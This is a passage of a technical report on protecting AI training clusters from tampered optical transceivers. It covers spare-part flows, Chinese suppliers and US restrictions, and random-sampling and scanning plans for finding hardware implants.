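| Copper cables in the GPU network, passive or active | 0 | 512 |
| Modules for storage and users' traffic | 640 | 640 |
| Copper management cables | About 380 | About 380 |
| Slower modules between management switches | About 20 | About 20 |

These figures are calculated from an assumed design, not counted in a working cluster, and they exclude the storage servers' own ports. Some operators save money by giving the upper layer less capacity, which requires fewer modules.

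Larger clusters need more modules per GPU. Two layers of 64-port switches can connect at most 2,048 ports at full capacity, so a cluster of 16,384 GPUs needs a third layer and three modules per GPU. That comes to 49,152 modules in the GPU network alone. The calculations below use a round 50,000.

Each kind of part needs its own reference sample, so a wider variety of parts also means more work. NVIDIA's *BlueField-2 Validated and Supported Cables and Modules*, a compatibility list for one family of network cards, has five part numbers for a single design of passive copper cable, one for each length from 1 to 3 metres, and another five for a similar cable that splits four ways. An operator who standardises on a few models and lengths will need far fewer reference samples.

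### Spares as a way in

Replacement parts enter the cluster after the original checks. If technicians replace 2% of the modules each year, a cluster with 50,000 modules receives 1,000 replacements a year, or about 19 a week. After five years, up to a tenth of the modules would have missed the original checks. At 5% a year, it would be up to a quarter. The real rate depends on the age of the modules, the temperature and how clean the connectors are, so operators should take it from their own repair records.

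Spares arrive slowly, so examining them takes little scanner time compared with examining the whole cluster. At five minutes each, 1,000 spares a year take about 83 hours, or less than two hours a week. An operator who can't scan all 50,000 original modules can therefore still scan every spare.

NVIDIA attributes 80% of transceiver link problems to dirty connectors, so a technician who replaces the module every time may be removing four healthy modules for each faulty one. The healthy modules probably go back on the spares shelf, often with no record of where they have been. Cleaning the connector first saves money and reduces the number of modules that people handle.

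### Who makes the modules

Chinese companies make most of the world's transceivers, though their share depends on what analysts count. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that they had about two-thirds of shipments in 2025 and about 60% of revenue from transceivers for data communications, according to the Korean news report *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce of about 56% of manufacturing capacity in 2026.

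Zhongji Innolight is the largest maker of data-centre transceivers, with 27% of the market. Its American competitors Coherent and Lumentum have comparable technology but can't replace the Chinese supply, according to a think-tank report cited in Business Standard's *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*. Innolight and Eoptolink, another large Chinese maker, both supply the biggest American cloud operators, according to a Reuters story that appeared in French as Boursorama's *Les mesures restrictives de Trump concernant les centres de données en Chine*.

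In June 2026 the US government added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) cites indirect ownership by the Chinese body that supervises state companies and a direct affiliation with the industry ministry. It does not allege that Innolight altered any product. Eoptolink is not on the list. The department had announced a nearly identical update in February and then withdrawn it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

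A supplier's 1260H listing has little direct effect on a private AI company. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) describes limits on Pentagon purchases from listed companies and on Pentagon contracts with firms that use those companies' lobbyists. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) gives 30 June 2026 as the start date of one purchasing ban and warns defence contractors and their suppliers about it. Cloud companies can still buy Innolight modules for their commercial customers.

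### The American restrictions on transceivers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has wider powers, because almost all electronic equipment gives off some radio energy and so needs FCC authorisation before sale in the United States. The FCC refuses authorisation to equipment on its Covered List, which names products that government bodies consider an unacceptable security risk.

In July 2026 the commission extended this ban to parts inside other companies' products. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) bars a device if it contains a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a company on the Covered List and the commission would have refused the same device made by that company. Some comments the commission cites in support list optical transceivers as such components. Trade groups objected that the term is too vague for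 manufacturers to know what it includes.

Quinn points out in *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* that the rule misses the largest Chinese transceiver makers because they are not on the Covered List. This probably explains why Kwon reported that the final rule left transceivers out. The commission also considered banning components from any company controlled by a foreign adversary, but declined for now. The rule took effect on 13 October. By early November, the commission had used it to block two products with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

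Reuters reported in August that the commission was drafting a broader ban, on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. According to Business Standard, officials would bar all new models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other companies lobbied against the ban and told officials that compliance could take up to ten years. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* describes a possible compromise that would ban only 3.2-terabit modules, which operators are not expected to install until 2029. Boursorama later reported that the plan was going ahead despite the lobbying, but that the administration could still drop it. Legal 500's list of foreign-made products on the Covered List as of 10 November 2026 included drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots, but not transceivers.

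Congress is considering a narrower measure that would apply only to government systems. On 25 September 2026, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026).

### Does the maker's nationality matter?

Quinn argues that of the three harms officials fear, only disruption of service is plausible, because a module can't read, store or send out data, and large operators encrypt traffic before it reaches the module. He notes that the FCC has named transceivers as a risk without citing an example of a malicious one.

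Quinn's argument is strong for an ordinary module at 800 gigabits per second but too sweeping as a claim about all transceivers, because commercial probes at 1 and 10 gigabits per second already copy packets and send them elsewhere. His point about encryption rests on Microsoft's statement that it encrypts all Azure traffic within and between regions by default. A customer would still need to ask whether that includes RDMA traffic between GPUs. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, found consultants divided on how serious the risk is.

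A ban based on nationality would help most against a manufacturer that cooperates with its own government. That manufacturer could alter every module of a model, including the reference samples. The ban would help much less against someone who intercepts shipments, a dishonest technician or an intruder in the firmware update system, because any of them can alter an American module as easily as a Chinese one.

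Operators can get some of the same protection by dividing purchases between two unrelated makers. If each maker's modules serve a separate set of spare paths, a fault or sabotage that affects one model would leave the other paths working, so the cluster would slow down but not stop. Using two makers requires twice as many reference samples, and it doesn't prevent an attacker from copying data, which may take only one link.

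Restrictions could make the supply less trustworthy in the short term. A shortage would push some buyers towards brokers and used parts, which are harder to trace. Schuman's article suggests that buyers may want to stock up before a ban. Five years of spares at 2% a year would be 5,000 modules in storage, where somebody could alter them long before anyone needs them.

### Optics built into switches

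Putting optics inside the switches would remove most of the pluggable modules. In a three-layer network, each server port accounts for three links, which have five ends at switches and one at the server's network card. If every switch had built-in optics, only the modules in the network cards would remain, and the 16,384-GPU cluster would have 8,192 modules instead of 49,152. A two-layer network would have three-quarters fewer.

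The functions of the replaced modules move to parts that are harder to examine or replace. Besides co-packaged optics, Quinn describes near-packaged optics, in which the manufacturer solders the optical unit to the board a few centimetres from the switch chip. Board inspection can cover that unit, but examining co-packaged optics would require seeing inside a very large and expensive chip package.

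Quinn also notes that both designs are much more expensive to service. A technician can't replace one bad port with a spare, so the whole board or switch may have to be sent away for repair. There are therefore fewer deliveries to check, but each one brings in equipment that handles far more traffic. The laser module remains pluggable. A compromised one could cut off the light to several links, but it could not copy their data because it supplies only light that carries no data.

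Larger pluggable modules also reduce the number of parts to screen. Eoptolink (2026) announced a liquid-cooled module that carries 12.8 terabits per second, as much as eight 1.6-terabit modules. One altered unit could disrupt eight times as much traffic as an altered 1.6-terabit module. The design allows up to 400 watts of cooling per module, and an implant's power use would be harder to detect in a module that draws that much. An extra 10 watts would add two-thirds to the power use of a 15-watt module but only 2.5% to that of a 400-watt module.

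### What a random sample can find

An operator who examines some of the parts at random can calculate the chance of finding an implant. If there are N parts, k of them have implants and the operator examines n, the chance of examining at least one altered part is

P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered part.

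Suppose an attacker has altered five of the 50,000 modules and the operator examines 5,000 at random. Each altered module has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance of examining at least one. Raising this to 95% would require examining about 22,500 modules. At an assumed five minutes each, that would take 1,875 hours, or 78 days on one scanner running around the clock.

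| Modules examined | Scanner time | 1 implant | 5 implants | 50 implants | 500 implants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42 hours | 1% | 5% | 39% | Over 99% |
| 5,000 | 417 hours | 10% | 41% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 22,500 | 1,875 hours | 45% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 50,000 | 4,167 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table assumes that the scanner never misses an implant. If so, a small sample is a good way to find a careless counterfeiter or a factory that altered 1% of its output, but not an intelligence agency that altered five modules. If an operator scans 5,000 of 50,000 modules and all pass, it can be 95% confident that the 50,000 include fewer than about 30 implants, but they could easily include five.

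The sample also has to be random. If examiners take modules from the top of each crate, an attacker who knows this can put the altered ones at the bottom. A computer should pick the serial numbers after delivery, and nobody outside the inspection team should know them before the inspection.

### Missed implants and false alarms

Real tests miss some implants and flag some genuine modules. Suppose the operator examines all 50,000 modules with a test that detects 90% of implants and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine modules. The test would find 4.5 of the five implants on average and raise about 50 false alarms. Only about one alarm in twelve would be real, so staff who had investigated the first twenty and found no implants might reasonably start to doubt the rest.

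The operator would almost certainly find at least one of the five implants, but would have only a 59% chance of finding all of them. Finding one may be enough to reveal the attack, but it does not make the cluster safe, because an implant on the right link can still function after the operator has found the other four.

For a sample of 5,000, the same 90% detection rate lowers the chance of finding an implant from 41% to about 38%. To get back to 95%, the operator would have to examine about 25,000 modules instead of 22,500. These small changes are misleading because they assume that the test misses implants at random, when in practice it may miss one kind every time. If an attacker has hidden a second die inside a chip's package and the scan is too coarse to reveal it, examining another 20,000 modules with the same settings won't help.

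Some alterations may escape every practical test. Quinn describes a study in which researchers built a malicious circuit into a working chip and activated it with a trigger that would "never be encountered by even the most diligent tester." He adds that nobody has documented such a circuit in a transceiver. The detection rate in the calculation is close to zero for this kind of alteration, so the operator has to rely on encryption and spare links.

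False alarms also come in groups. If a factory changes its supplier of voltage regulators halfway through the year, every later module will differ from the reference sample, and a scan might flag thousands of them. The operator can resolve these together with one explanation from the manufacturer and a new reference sample. A difference in a single module deserves more attention than one in 2,000 modules, unless the operator suspects the manufacturer.

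A second test removes most false alarms. If CT or teardown wrongly confirms only 1% of the genuine modules that the first test flagged, 50 false alarms fall to 0.5 on average. The second test has to measure something different, because repeating the first scan would probably flag the same harmless regulator again.

### Purchasing and random allocation

Good screening starts before delivery. The FCC cites guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that recommends tracking logic-bearing components, including with a bill of materials, which lists the parts inside a product. The commission is also considering whether to require such lists for hardware and software. For a module, a useful list would name the maker and model of the DSP, microcontroller and memory chips. An examiner could then check an X-ray image against the list, even without a trusted sample.

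Many operators already have to restrict which parts they buy, because host makers publish lists of compatible ones. NVIDIA's list covers compatibility, not security, but an operator can use it as the basis for a shorter list of approved models and suppliers. A purchase contract can also require the supplier to send every module's serial number, factory and hardware revision separately from the shipment. Anyone who swapped a module in transit would then have to make the replacement match that record.

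Operators can also hide a module's destination by sending all deliveries to a general warehouse and deciding later which data centre gets each one. An attacker who intercepts a crate then doesn't know whether it will reach the AI cluster. This is a reasonable inference from how interdiction works, not an established rule.

A computer can assign modules to ports at random. Suppose 1,000 of the cluster's 50,000 ports are especially sensitive. An attacker who could choose the port would need only one altered module to reach a sensitive one. With random assignment, even five altered modules would have only about a 10% chance of putting at least one in a sensitive port. Random assignment costs almost nothing if the modules are the same model, but a technician with access could still move modules afterwards. Someone could detect such a move by comparing the host's record of serial numbers with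 the assignment.

### Checks on every part

Software can check the identity and firmware of every module because nothing has to be taken apart. The host reads the serial number, compares it with the supplier's record and looks for duplicates. It also runs the CMIS certificate challenge on modules that support it. The host then installs a firmware file that the operator obtained directly from the manufacturer.

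A slow firmware update may take an hour, but a 64-port switch can update 64 modules at once. Ten such switches could process 50,000 modules in about 78 hours, plus the time to plug them in. It may be simpler to install the modules in their final ports and process them there before the cluster connects to any other network. Either way, the operator should reinstall the switches' software before using them for real work, in case a module has attacked its host.

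Since certificates are optional, operators should record which models can't prove their identity and put them in the less sensitive ports.

### Scanning the sensitive links more closely

When scanner time is limited, an operator gains more by examining the links most useful to an attacker than by enlarging the random sample. In most clusters these are the links to outside networks, the connections between management switches, and the links that carry whole checkpoints out of storage. Suppose these links use 1,000 modules. At 30 minutes per full CT scan, one machine would take 500 hours, or about three weeks, to scan them all. If an attacker has put five implants in those links, the operator would have five chances to recognise one. A random sample of 1,000 modules from the whole cluster would have about a 10% chance of including any of the five.

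Copper management cables are easier to screen. A cluster with 16,384 GPUs might have about 6,000 of them, but a 2D X-ray of each is usually enough, and false alarms should be rare.

The random sample is still worth keeping for the other links, because it discourages large-scale tampering and can reveal alterations that nobody expected. For a cluster with 50,000 modules, the whole programme might look like this:

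| Step | Parts | Equipment time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component lists and approved models | All | Little | NIST guidance cited by the FCC; host makers' compatibility lists |
| Random assignment to ports | All | Little | Inference |
| Identity check and firmware installation | All 50,000 | 78 hours on ten switches | Commands defined in CMIS; applying them to every part is inference |
| Short scan of a random sample | 5,000 | 417 hours | Inference |
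| CT of modules for sensitive links | 1,000 | 500 hours | Inference |
| Short scan of every spare | 1,000 a year | 83 hours a year | Inference |
| Teardown | Failed parts and unexplained alarms | Laboratory time | Inference |

The scans take about 1,000 hours in the first year, a little over half the time needed for a 95% chance of finding five randomly placed implants. They concentrate on the links where an implant would do the most harm, but have only about a 41% chance of including one of five implants scattered through the ordinary links. An operator who considers that unacceptable needs more scanners or better encryption.

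### Spares, returns and confirmed finds

Spares need the same protection as installed modules. The operator can keep them in a locked store, seal them in numbered bags after scanning and record who takes each one. Having the store's software pick a spare at random is safer than letting the technician choose. Modules stored for years also need new firmware before use, because the old version may have known flaws.

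The operator should treat any module that has left the building as new when it comes back, whether from repair, a loan or another site. Manufacturers often replace a faulty module with a different unit under warranty, so its serial number may not match the original. The operator should get the new number directly from the manufacturer instead of copying it from the label.

Operators can tear down failed modules without losing anything of value, except perhaps a warranty claim. At the assumed replacement rate, an operator could open 100 a year and still return 900. Failed modules are not a random sample, because older and hotter modules fail more often. But an implant that disrupts links would be more common among removed modules than among those still working, so sampling from failures may help the search.

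If an examiner confirms an implant, the operator should stop relying on the sampling plan. Whoever altered one module has probably altered others, most likely in the same shipment, from the same supplier or handled by the same technicians. The operator should check all of these parts for the same alteration, including spares and modules that have already passed. It should also change any passwords and keys that crossed the affected link in readable form, since the implant may have sent them out months earlier.
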